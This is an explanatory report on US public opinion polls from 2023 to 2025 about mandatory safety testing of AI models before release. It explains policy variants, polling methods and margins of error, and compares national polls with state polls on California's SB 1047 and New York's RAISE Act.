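# US public support for mandatory safety testing of AI models before release, 2023 to 2025

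## What a testing mandate is and how to read a poll about it

A testing mandate for artificial intelligence is a law that requires AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities or faults before the public can use them. The United States has no such federal law. Legislators have proposed several since 2023, mostly for "advanced" or "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Pollsters have asked Americans over the same period whether they would support such a law.

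Pollsters have asked about different policies. Some describe a law that makes companies run tests, while others describe a government office that must approve each model. A respondent may well support the first and not the second. Pollsters also differ in whom they survey and which answers they allow. Either choice can change a result by more than the reported margin of error of a few points.

### Five policies that go by the name of testing

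When testing before release is voluntary, a company decides which tests to run and may stop testing whenever it likes. A testing mandate makes it illegal to skip the tests. If the law requires only testing, though, the company could still release a model that does badly on them.

A duty to report requires a company to give its test results to a government agency or publish them. Lawmakers can impose this without requiring any particular test, in which case a company that tests little has little to report. Under independent review, outside experts run the tests or check the ones the company ran, which addresses the concern that companies are judging their own products. Government certification, the strongest rule, bars a model's release until a public body approves it. An agency can therefore block a release by doing nothing, which it can't do under a plain duty to test.

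Two federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 combine these parts in very different ways. The AI company Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Large developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on them, and registered outside evaluators would review both the developers and the models. The draft does not require certification, and the government could block a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

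Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill much closer to certification, the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A person who likes the first bill but dislikes this one would answer "yes" if a pollster asked only whether the government should require safety testing.

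Each of these rules must also define which models it covers. Lawmakers can do this by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by the developer's size. In 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before developers make the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) widely available. A poll question can include little of this detail. Respondents who hear "the most powerful AI models" must decide for themselves which models that means, and some will think of the chatbot on their phone.

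### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

The federal government began with voluntary testing. On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out in part by independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more firms, including Nvidia and IBM, made the same pledge on September 12 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed to a White House document accompanying the July pledge, which explained that commitments about particular systems applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so they did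 not cover models already on sale.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are, roughly, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report how these models performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government had written guidance for those tests, companies had to report the results of any they had conducted on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. The interim reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A senior official quoted by CIO Dive understood that the threshold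 would not cover any system then on the market.

This order was a reporting requirement under the distinctions above, though people sometimes remember it as a testing mandate. Companies had to give the government their test results, but nobody had to approve a model before its release.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of other Biden-era measures, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Congress did not replace it. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority over the development or use of AI. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law. The government did test some models by agreement with developers. The Congressional Research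 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes arrangements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, though these covered only some developers and did not make the results public.

At the end of 2025, as in early 2023, there was no federal testing mandate, though there were more promises. This did not change in 2026, when the White House again chose voluntary review. Some states went further, or tried to, as California did with its bill SB 1047. Poll questions about a federal mandate have therefore always described a hypothetical law, and respondents have judged it without any experience of its costs or how well it worked.

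### Who answers

A poll of adults covers people aged 18 and over, including those who cannot or do not vote. A poll of registered voters leaves out adults who are not registered. A poll of likely voters is narrower still, covering only the people the pollster expects to vote, usually based on their stated intentions or voting record. Voters are on average older and better educated than adults as a whole, so a poll of likely voters and a poll of adults can give different figures in the same week even if no one has changed their mind.

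For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in panel, people sign up online to take surveys, and the pollster tries afterwards to make those who answered resemble the country.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the polling firm YouGov did this for a June 2018 survey. YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its panel and matched them by gender, age, race and education to a target sample drawn from a large Census Bureau survey, which left 2,000 people. It then weighted their answers, counting some people's more heavily than others', so that the group matched the target on those traits and on region. Finally, it adjusted the weights to account for how people had voted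 for president in 2016.

Weighting corrects only for the traits on the list. If people who join survey panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, the weights don't remove that difference, and it could affect answers to a question about AI. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, notes that people without internet access have no chance of being in an opt-in panel, and that they are probably a small part of all those who would never join one.

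Pew Research Center (2023) tested the accuracy of probability panels and opt-in samples against 28 fairly reliable benchmarks, such as government statistics. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. No such benchmark exists for support for AI testing, so readers cannot check those polls the same way. If a poll found 75% support for a proposal, an error of six points would still leave a clear majority, but it could erase the majority in a poll that found 52%.

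### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result in 95 of 100 repeated polls. For a simple random sample it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people who took the poll. The reasoning is short. Each respondent is like a toss of a weighted coin that lands on "support" with probability *p*, and the variance of one toss is p(1 − p). Averaging over *n* people divides the variance by *n*. The square root gives the typical size of the miss, and 95% of misses fall within 1.96 times that size.

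In a poll of 1,000 respondents with 50% support, p(1 − p) is 0.25, the square root of 0.25/1,000 is 0.0158, and the margin is 3.1 points. Pollsters normally quote the margin for 50% support because it is the largest; at 70% support, it would be 2.8 points. The 3.1-point margin applies to the topline, the result for the whole sample. In a crosstab, which breaks the result down by group, *n* is the size of the group. If 340 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the margin for Republicans is 5.3 points.

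The gap between two poll results has a larger margin of error than either result alone. For two independent groups, it is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. At 50% support, that is about 7.5 points between 340 Democrats and 340 Republicans, and about 4.4 points between two waves (separate fieldings of a repeated survey) of 1,000 people each. A party gap of five points in one ordinary poll, or a rise of three points from one year to the next, could therefore be due to chance alone.

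Weighting widens all of these margins. If young adults are 20% of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 people who answered, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else slightly less than once. A fifth of the result then depends on just 100 people, and the sample is only as precise as an unweighted one of 900. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect, and multiply the simple margin by its square root. In a July 2023 survey of 3,159 adults, the research organization NORC (2023) reported a design effect of 1.76, which raised the margin from 1.7 points to 2.3. That survey included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian American respondents, who were then weighted down, so its design effect is not typical of every poll. The table applies the same design effect to other sample sizes to show how much weighting can widen the margin.

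| Respondents | Simple margin at 50% | With a design effect of 1.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 340 | 5.3 points | 7.1 points |

A careful pollster states which of the two margins it is giving. The disclosure rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) call for this in probability surveys (*TI Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026).

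The margin of error for an opt-in panel is only an approximation, however carefully the pollster adjusts it. The formula assumes random selection, but the panelists volunteered. It estimates the chance variation that would remain if weighting had removed every bias, and weighting may not have done so. A larger sample does not solve this problem, because its members are still volunteers. Pollsters disagree about whether to print the margin. In a slide at AAPOR's conference, Gary Langer, who runs a polling firm, quoted the association's statement that a margin of sampling error on an opt-in sample is "misleading" (Langer 2026). Yet AAPOR (2016) listed the simple formula among four common ways to express the precision of such samples. It is sensible to treat the printed margin as a minimum.

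### What the answers on offer do

Most polls on AI testing use a support-or-oppose question, in which the pollster describes one proposal and asks whether the respondent favors it. The question need not mention drawbacks or alternatives, so anyone who finds testing broadly sensible can say yes. In a forced-choice question, the respondent must pick one of two or more policies, such as mandatory testing, a ban or no new rules. Support for testing will usually be lower in this format, because people who prefer a ban but might also accept testing are not counted as supporting it. A select-all question lets people tick as many items on a list as they like. An unticked box might mean opposition, indifference or a quick skim, so if 45% of respondents tick "safety testing", it does not follow that the other 55% oppose it.

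Last, pollsters choose whether to offer "not sure" as an answer. Many people choose it when asked about AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that about one in five answered "I don't know" when asked about less familiar organizations that might manage AI. They also cite a 2018 Brookings Institution survey in which half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

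Without a "not sure" option, undecided respondents have to pick a side. Suppose a poll finds 60% in support, 20% opposed and 20% not sure. A second poll that asks the same question without "not sure" would find 75% to 25% if the undecided split as the others did, or 70% to 30% if they split evenly. Support and opposition both rise in either case, though no one has come to a firmer view. Recalculating the first poll among only the people who gave an opinion also gives 75% support (60 out of 80). But that matches the second poll only if the undecided lean the same way as everyone else, and people with no settled view may simply agree with whatever the pollster proposes.

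## National polls that asked about a single testing proposal

Most Americans say yes when pollsters ask whether they support a single safety requirement for AI. In the national opt-in polls of 2023 to 2025, support usually fell between 64% and 77%, and opposition rarely exceeded 20%. But hardly any of these questions described a simple requirement to test. Pollsters asked about drug-style approval, licenses and proof of safety, and the proposal that drew the most support was a voluntary promise.

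### Regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs

Early in 2023, several pollsters explained AI regulation by comparing it to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 adults that April whether a federal agency should regulate AI in a similar way. It estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% answering "don't know". (Its report dates the survey to April 14 in one place and April 21 in another.)

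The 70% who said yes probably include both supporters of government certification and people who want some kind of oversight. Taken literally, the comparison implies certification, but the question covered all AI and did not mention tests or the release of a model. Someone who only wanted a federal agency to monitor the industry could also have said yes.

The respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of survey takers. To estimate national opinion from their answers, Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification. It built a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It then predicted the answer for each combination of traits, such as older Republican women with a college degree in Ohio, and combined the predictions, weighting each by the number of such people in the country. The model did not include how often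 people use the internet, so Rethink Priorities checked that trait with a separate set of weights, and the estimates barely changed.

Two polls in early 2023 asked about an FDA-like agency for AI and found different levels of opposition. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, lists a March 2023 Public First survey of 2,052 people in which 50% called such an agency for AI models a good idea and 23% a bad idea. A Monmouth University phone poll that January had found 55% in favor and 41% opposed.

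Much of the 20-point gap in support between Public First and Rethink Priorities comes from people who took no side, who made up 27% of Public First's sample and 9% of Rethink Priorities' estimate. Among those who took a side, support was 68% and 77%, respectively. The wording may also have mattered, because Public First asked about creating a new agency, which some people may dislike even if they want the government to regulate AI. Opinion is unlikely to have swung by 20 points in three months.

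Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was new to most of its respondents and that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. It also estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many supporters of a federal regulator must therefore have given the subject little thought.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls of 2023

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from July 18 to 21, 2023, for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards* reports that 65% supported requiring advanced models to be shown to be safe before release, while 11% opposed it. The reported margin of error was 3.3 points. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before they answered.

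Demonstrating safety requires more than testing, because a company could test its model, get bad results, and so fail to show that the model was safe. Someone would also have to judge the demonstration, and the question did not name anyone. Respondents may simply have heard the familiar principle that companies shouldn't sell dangerous products.

The same survey described a much more demanding package, in which companies would need a license to produce advanced models, all such models would undergo a safety evaluation, and independent experts would audit them. Support was 64% and opposition 13%, almost the same as for the less demanding proposal despite the extra requirements. Perhaps most supporters of testing also want licenses and audits, but it seems more likely that many of them were responding to the general idea of checking AI and paid little attention to the details.

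In autumn 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,132 registered voters, recruited through the online survey marketplace Lucid, about President Biden's executive order on AI. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's* reports that 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. The order required some companies to report test results, but it also dealt with many other matters, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a testing mandate.

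Another question in that poll came closer. In response, 71% said testing and monitoring of large training runs (the computing jobs that produce a model) were important and should become stronger, while 10% said such requirements unduly restricted companies. The first answer combines two opinions, so a voter who considered testing important but the existing rules strict enough would fit neither answer. The question also concerned training, which happens well before release.

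The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of December 13, 2023 asked the clearest question about mandatory pre-release testing. It found that 67% supported requiring tests of all AI models before release to make sure that nobody could use them to create biological weapons. The proposal specified a legal requirement, a deadline and a danger, but not who would run the tests. Biological weapons are also about the most frightening reason a pollster could give for testing, so the result might not apply to tests for other problems, such as software faults.

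The December poll also described the European Union's AI Act and asked whether the United States needed similar testing requirements for powerful "foundational" models, with safety taking priority over speed, and 64% said yes. The institute's announcement gave no opposition figure for either testing question. It also called the 1,222 respondents adults in one sentence and voters in another, so it is unclear which group was polled.

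### Ipsos and YouGov's own questions

Ipsos polled 1,000 adults on July 24, 2023, three days after seven AI companies made safety pledges at the White House. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 77% supported companies committing to internal and external security testing. According to AI Impacts, the question specified testing before release, and 14% were opposed. The 77% is the highest support for testing in any of these polls, but the policy was voluntary.

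Ipsos then asked whether Congress should turn the pledges into legal requirements, and 71% agreed while 16% disagreed. This result comes closer to measuring support for mandatory testing, but the pledges also covered things such as labeling AI-generated content and researching AI's risks to society, so someone who cared only about labeling could have agreed too. Only 32% of respondents were familiar with the news about the pledges. Ipsos does not publish a margin of error for online polls of this kind, but it gave a credibility interval, a similar range based on a statistical model, of 5.3 points after accounting for weighting.

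In a separate Ipsos question, also listed in the AI Impacts catalogue, 74% of respondents supported requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications and 12% opposed it. The catalogue dates the question to April 2023, but Ipsos (2023) reports a survey of the same size, 1,120 adults, conducted June 23 to 26. The license would apply to the developer and would not necessarily involve testing each model.

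In November, Ipsos asked about parts of Biden's order and found that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards for testing whether AI systems are safe (*There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*). The government can write such standards without requiring anyone to use them.

YouGov conducted the AI Policy Institute's July survey but did not necessarily write the questions. Of the polls YouGov ran for itself up to January 2024, the AI Impacts catalogue lists none that asked about testing before release. YouGov's later questions on AI rules include one about increasing regulation of AI technology (*Policy Support*, 2024) and one about whether the AI industry should face more or less regulation (*Industry regulation*, 2025). Neither included a testing proposal, and a person could want more regulation for other reasons, such as copyright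 or children's use of chatbots.

### Proof of safety in 2025

The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online from September 6 to 11, 2025, for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them to the public, 12% said they should not and 12% were unsure. The question covered all AI systems and did not name a tester, set a standard of proof or mention any drawback.

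Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 79% said yes, 10% were opposed, and 10% were unsure. If these voters are part of the adult sample, only about six in ten of the other 300 adults said yes, so a poll of voters alone would have somewhat overstated support among adults. The published margin of error for the full sample, 2.19 points, is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 people, so it does not account for weighting.

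In the published results, the preceding question was whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. If Bullfinch asked the questions in that order, thinking about these dangers may have made respondents more likely to want proof of safety. But only 63% answered yes to the question about danger, so at least 13% of adults wanted proof of safety without having said that AI could soon be used dangerously.

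Bullfinch also asked the same people to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and faster progress with less oversight. 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. The question was about oversight in general, so it doesn't show how many people would stop supporting proof of safety if it slowed AI down, but it is a reason not to assume that all of the 76% would still support it.

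In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people whether they supported or opposed a bill that would, among other things, make the federal AI Safety Institute permanent and set up testing facilities at government laboratories. 47% supported the bill, 16% opposed it and 38% were not sure (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). The bill would not have required any company to test its models. The large undecided share suggests that people find it harder to judge an unfamiliar agency than a demand that companies make safe products.

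That autumn, Bryson Gillette Insights also asked about regulating AI like drugs, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It surveyed 2,000 adults online from September 29 to October 5, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Respondents first read about the possible benefits and risks of advanced AI. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ranks regulation like that of pharmaceuticals second among several approaches. It came behind heavily regulated development, which nearly three-quarters supported, and ahead of an immediate pause, which just under two-thirds supported.

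Regulation like that of software also ranked above the pause. About two-thirds of adults or more supported each approach, so at least a quarter must have supported both, even though software makers don't generally need a regulator's approval before a release. Supporting a proposal evidently doesn't mean preferring it to the alternatives.

Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters in May 2025. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports their findings on child safety and a proposed ban on state AI laws, but includes no question on testing.

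### Comparing the results

The table lists the questions that came closest to a testing requirement and have a national figure available. Where the pollster published only support and opposition, the "not sure" column shows the remainder, marked with an asterisk. This remainder may include people who skipped the question. The last column shows support as a percentage of those who took a side.

| Field dates | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Proposal in substance | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with a view |
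|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, via Prolific | 2,444 adults | Federal agency regulates AI as the FDA does drugs | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
| June 23–26, 2023 | Ipsos | 1,120 adults | Developers must obtain licenses or certifications | 74% | 12% | 14%* | 86% |
| July 18–21, 2023 | AI Policy Institute, YouGov | 1,001 voters | Advanced models must demonstrate safety before release | 65% | 11% | 24%* | 86% |
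| July 18–21, 2023 | AI Policy Institute, YouGov | 1,001 voters | License, safety evaluation and independent audit for advanced models | 64% | 13% | 23%* | 83% |
| July 24, 2023 | Ipsos | 1,000 adults | Companies commit voluntarily to security testing before release | 77% | 14% | 9%* | 85% |
| July 24, 2023 | Ipsos | 1,000 adults | Congress makes the White House pledges law | 71% | 16% | 13%* | 82% |
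| Autumn 2023 | AI Policy Institute, via Lucid | 1,132 registered voters | Biden's executive order | 69% | 15% | 16%* | 82% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI Policy Institute, via Lucid | 1,132 registered voters | Stronger testing and monitoring of large training runs | 71% | 10% | 19%* | 88% |
| December 13, 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,222 adults or voters | Test all models for bioweapons use before release | 67% | not published | not published | – |
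| December 13, 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,222 adults or voters | Testing requirements for powerful "foundational" models, as in the EU | 64% | not published | not published | – |
| September 6–11, 2025 | Demand Progress, Bullfinch Group | 2,000 adults | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |

Much of the variation in support comes from differences in how many people were undecided. Excluding the FDA question, support ranges from 64% to 77% among all respondents, but only from 82% to 88% among those with an opinion (last column). The July 2023 and September 2025 questions about showing that a model is safe differ by 11 points among all respondents and by almost nothing among those with an opinion.

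Whether a question covered all AI or only advanced models made no obvious difference. The lowest figures include those from the two July 2023 questions about advanced models, while the Demand Progress question covered all AI. Few questions specified who would do the testing, and almost none included an argument against the proposal. The question about training runs did so most directly, by offering as an answer the view that such requirements unduly restrict companies, which only 10% chose.

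Naming a government body may matter more. The FDA question drew the lowest support among people who gave an opinion, and a survey not in the table found a similar pattern in the UK. Deltapoll interviewed people in nine countries, including 1,126 American adults, from October 9 to 13, 2023, for the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. In the UK, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, but only 62% supported evaluation by a government-backed safety institute. The published summary gives no separate American figure for expert testing, only a range of 59% to 76% across the nine countries, and the British gap may not hold in the United States.

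Most of the sponsors want more regulation. The AI Policy Institute says it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to shape public opinion as well as measure it. Demand Progress also uses polls in its campaigns. In December 2025, it asked Democrats how they would react if their own member of Congress backed a bill to stop states from regulating AI (Demand Progress, 2025). Rethink Priorities is mainly a research group, but it wrote that its estimates could inform advocacy on AI risk. Ipsos is the only sponsor in the table with no evident stake in the policy.

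Among people with a view, Ipsos found 82% to 86% support, within the range of the AI Policy Institute's results. Ipsos should have found less support than the campaigners did if advocacy had inflated their results, so the overlap is some reassurance about the published numbers, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. The overlap cannot show whether sponsors held back less favorable polls. AI Impacts raises that possibility about Rethink Priorities, and it applies at least as much to groups that poll to persuade Congress.

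## Polls on state bills that required testing

The national polls were about hypothetical laws. In 2024, supporters and opponents of an actual California bill that required testing, Senate Bill 1047, both polled Californians on it. Support ranged from 28% to 77%, depending on how they described the bill.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, along with costly adaptations of them. It required developers to write and follow a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the state Attorney General could sue. The bill did not require a public body to approve a model before its release.

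Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)).

### How pollsters described SB 1047

For its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research interviewed 800 Californians from the state's voter file who were likely to vote that November, by phone and online, from May 18 to 22, 2024. The survey described a proposal that would require companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as a power grid shutdown or the creation of biological weapons, the company would have to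 add "reasonable safeguards". The Attorney General could hold companies accountable for failing to do so.

The firm reported that 77% of respondents supported the proposal, including 55% who supported it strongly, with both figures given as percentages of the whole sample. The margin of error was 3.5 points. The firm's summary does not include figures for opposed or unsure respondents. The description of the proposal did not name the bill or mention any cost or objection. Support rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the bill's main provisions. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the poll.

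The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which ran several of the 2023 national polls, surveyed 1,000 Californians online about SB 1047 on July 9, 2024. AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It also told them that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought the bill would drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure, with a margin of error of 5.2 points.

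AIPI also asked these people about parts of the bill, and 67% supported requiring companies to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, while 11% opposed it and 22% were not sure. AIPI's press release, *New Poll*, instead gives 73% support for testing, and 70% among tech workers. Both figures match the results for a different item, an emergency shutdown capability. AIPI's *SB1047 California Poll Crosstabs* (2024) put tech workers' support for testing at 60%, so AIPI appears to have copied the wrong results into the release.

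On August 4 and 5, the AI Policy Institute polled another 1,000 California voters and found that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Support and opposition had both grown since July, as the share who took no side fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in August. In the August poll, 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.

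A few days later, from August 9 to 12, the firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online and got a very different result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the questions in full. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules could drive companies and jobs out of the state.

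In the poll, 28% supported SB 1047, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral, with a margin of error of 3.09 percentage points. The question did not mention testing or give any reason to support the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the poll, opposed the bill because it believed the bill would stifle innovation (CalChamber (2024)). A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question used the bill's own language on penalties. But the question referred to small startups, and a startup that could spend $100 million training one model would not be small.

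AIPI released another poll in late August that found 70% support, according to The American Prospect. Critics had objected to AIPI's wording, so it wrote a September poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* listed safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. Under the bill, developers would submit their own statements of compliance rather than be certified by the government. Opponents' main argument was now that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that others can download and adapt).

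In a poll of 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Support was close to AIPI's early August result but eight points below its late August one. Biased wording in AIPI's earlier polls may have added some support, but it probably doesn't account for the majority. Support was weaker when the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, with 48% siding with the bill's supporters, 33% siding with its critics and 19% unsure.

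### Which descriptions went with high and low support

The table compares the main questions, and the New York poll is discussed below. An asterisk again marks the percentage left after subtracting support and opposition.

| Field dates | Pollster | What respondents learned about the bill | Arguments | Support | Oppose | Not sure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22, 2024 | David Binder Research | Tests before release, reasonable safeguards, catastrophic risks | None against | 77% | not published | not published |
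| July 9, 2024 | AIPI | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| August 9–12, 2024 | Bold Decision | State agency, heavy fines on small startups | Only against | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| September 13–14, 2024 | AIPI with Dean Ball | Safety protocols, audits, state board, lawsuits | Both sides | 62% | 25% | 13%* |
| May 15–20, 2025 | Beacon Research, New York | Exact question not published | not published | 84% | 8% | 8%* |

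AIPI found 65% support the week before the Bold Decision poll and 62% a month later, so a change in public opinion can't plausibly explain Bold Decision's result. The gap is also too large to be explained by sampling chance, although the published margins of error are not strictly comparable. Binder's and Bold Decision's margins match the formula for a simple random sample, while AIPI's July margin is much wider, presumably because it allows for weighting.

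Support in California was highest when respondents heard about tests before release, "reasonable safeguards" and specific disasters, and lowest when they heard about bureaucrats, fines on startups and lost jobs. The pollsters changed many phrases at once, so the effect of each one can't be isolated. How a pollster presents an objection also matters. AIPI's July question included warnings about small developers and about companies leaving the state, yet only 20% opposed the bill. AIPI attributed those warnings to opponents and also gave the supporters' case, whereas Bold Decision stated the threat to startups as a fact about the law.

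AIPI's questions about parts of the bill allow a better comparison because the same people answered them. Support was 67% for testing and 53% for a new Frontier Model Division, a state office that would oversee compliance. Opposition was almost the same, at 11% and 13%, but the share who were not sure rose from 22% to 34%. Mentioning a new agency seems to have made people unsure more often than opposed. The agency in Bold Decision's poll would have had broader powers, but the fines and job losses probably contributed more to the 46% opposition in that poll.

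### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have required large developers of advanced models to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that risked mass casualties or billion-dollar damage (Tech Brew, *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025). IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* adds that developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them annually and disclose safety incidents.

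Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered New York voters online from May 15 to 20, shortly before the bill passed. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reports that 84% supported the bill and 8% opposed it, with a credibility interval of 3.5 points. Shelter runs Beacon, and his article is labeled as sponsored content but does not name a sponsor.

The article does not print the question either. It describes the bill much as Binder's poll did, saying that companies would test for catastrophic risks before release and add reasonable safeguards, or answer to the Attorney General. If respondents read a similar description with no opposing argument, very high support is unsurprising.

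Some of Beacon's figures are also hard to reconcile, and the article doesn't explain them. It reports support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. For the total to be only 84%, Hispanic voters would have to be over half the sample, or voters from other groups would have to be much less supportive.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after major changes. She had proposed replacing its text with wording from SB 53, a weaker law California adopted that September, but legislators won back some stronger provisions (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). The signed law requires risk assessment plans and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). Beacon's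 respondents were asked about the earlier bill, so their 84% support may not apply to the final law.

### What these states can tell us about the country

California and New York both lean Democratic, and Democrats supported these bills more than Republicans did in every poll above that published party results. If Democrats, independents and Republicans each made up a third of voters, support would fall roughly from 59% to 55% in AIPI's July poll, from 62% to 60% in its September poll, from 77% to 76% in Binder's and from 84% to 80% in Beacon's. These changes are far smaller than the effect of how the polls described the bills.

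This adjustment assumes that a Republican in California has the same view as one in Ohio, which may not be true. California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Californian voters may worry more about losing AI jobs, or know more about AI products. They also lived through a public fight over the bill.

Some people who favor federal regulation of AI might oppose a state testing bill but accept the same requirement from Congress. A company can't escape a federal mandate by moving from California to Texas. In the Bold Decision poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to set AI safety policy, 25% preferred the states and 24% were unsure. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted the state to take the lead, while 34% wanted only federal regulation.

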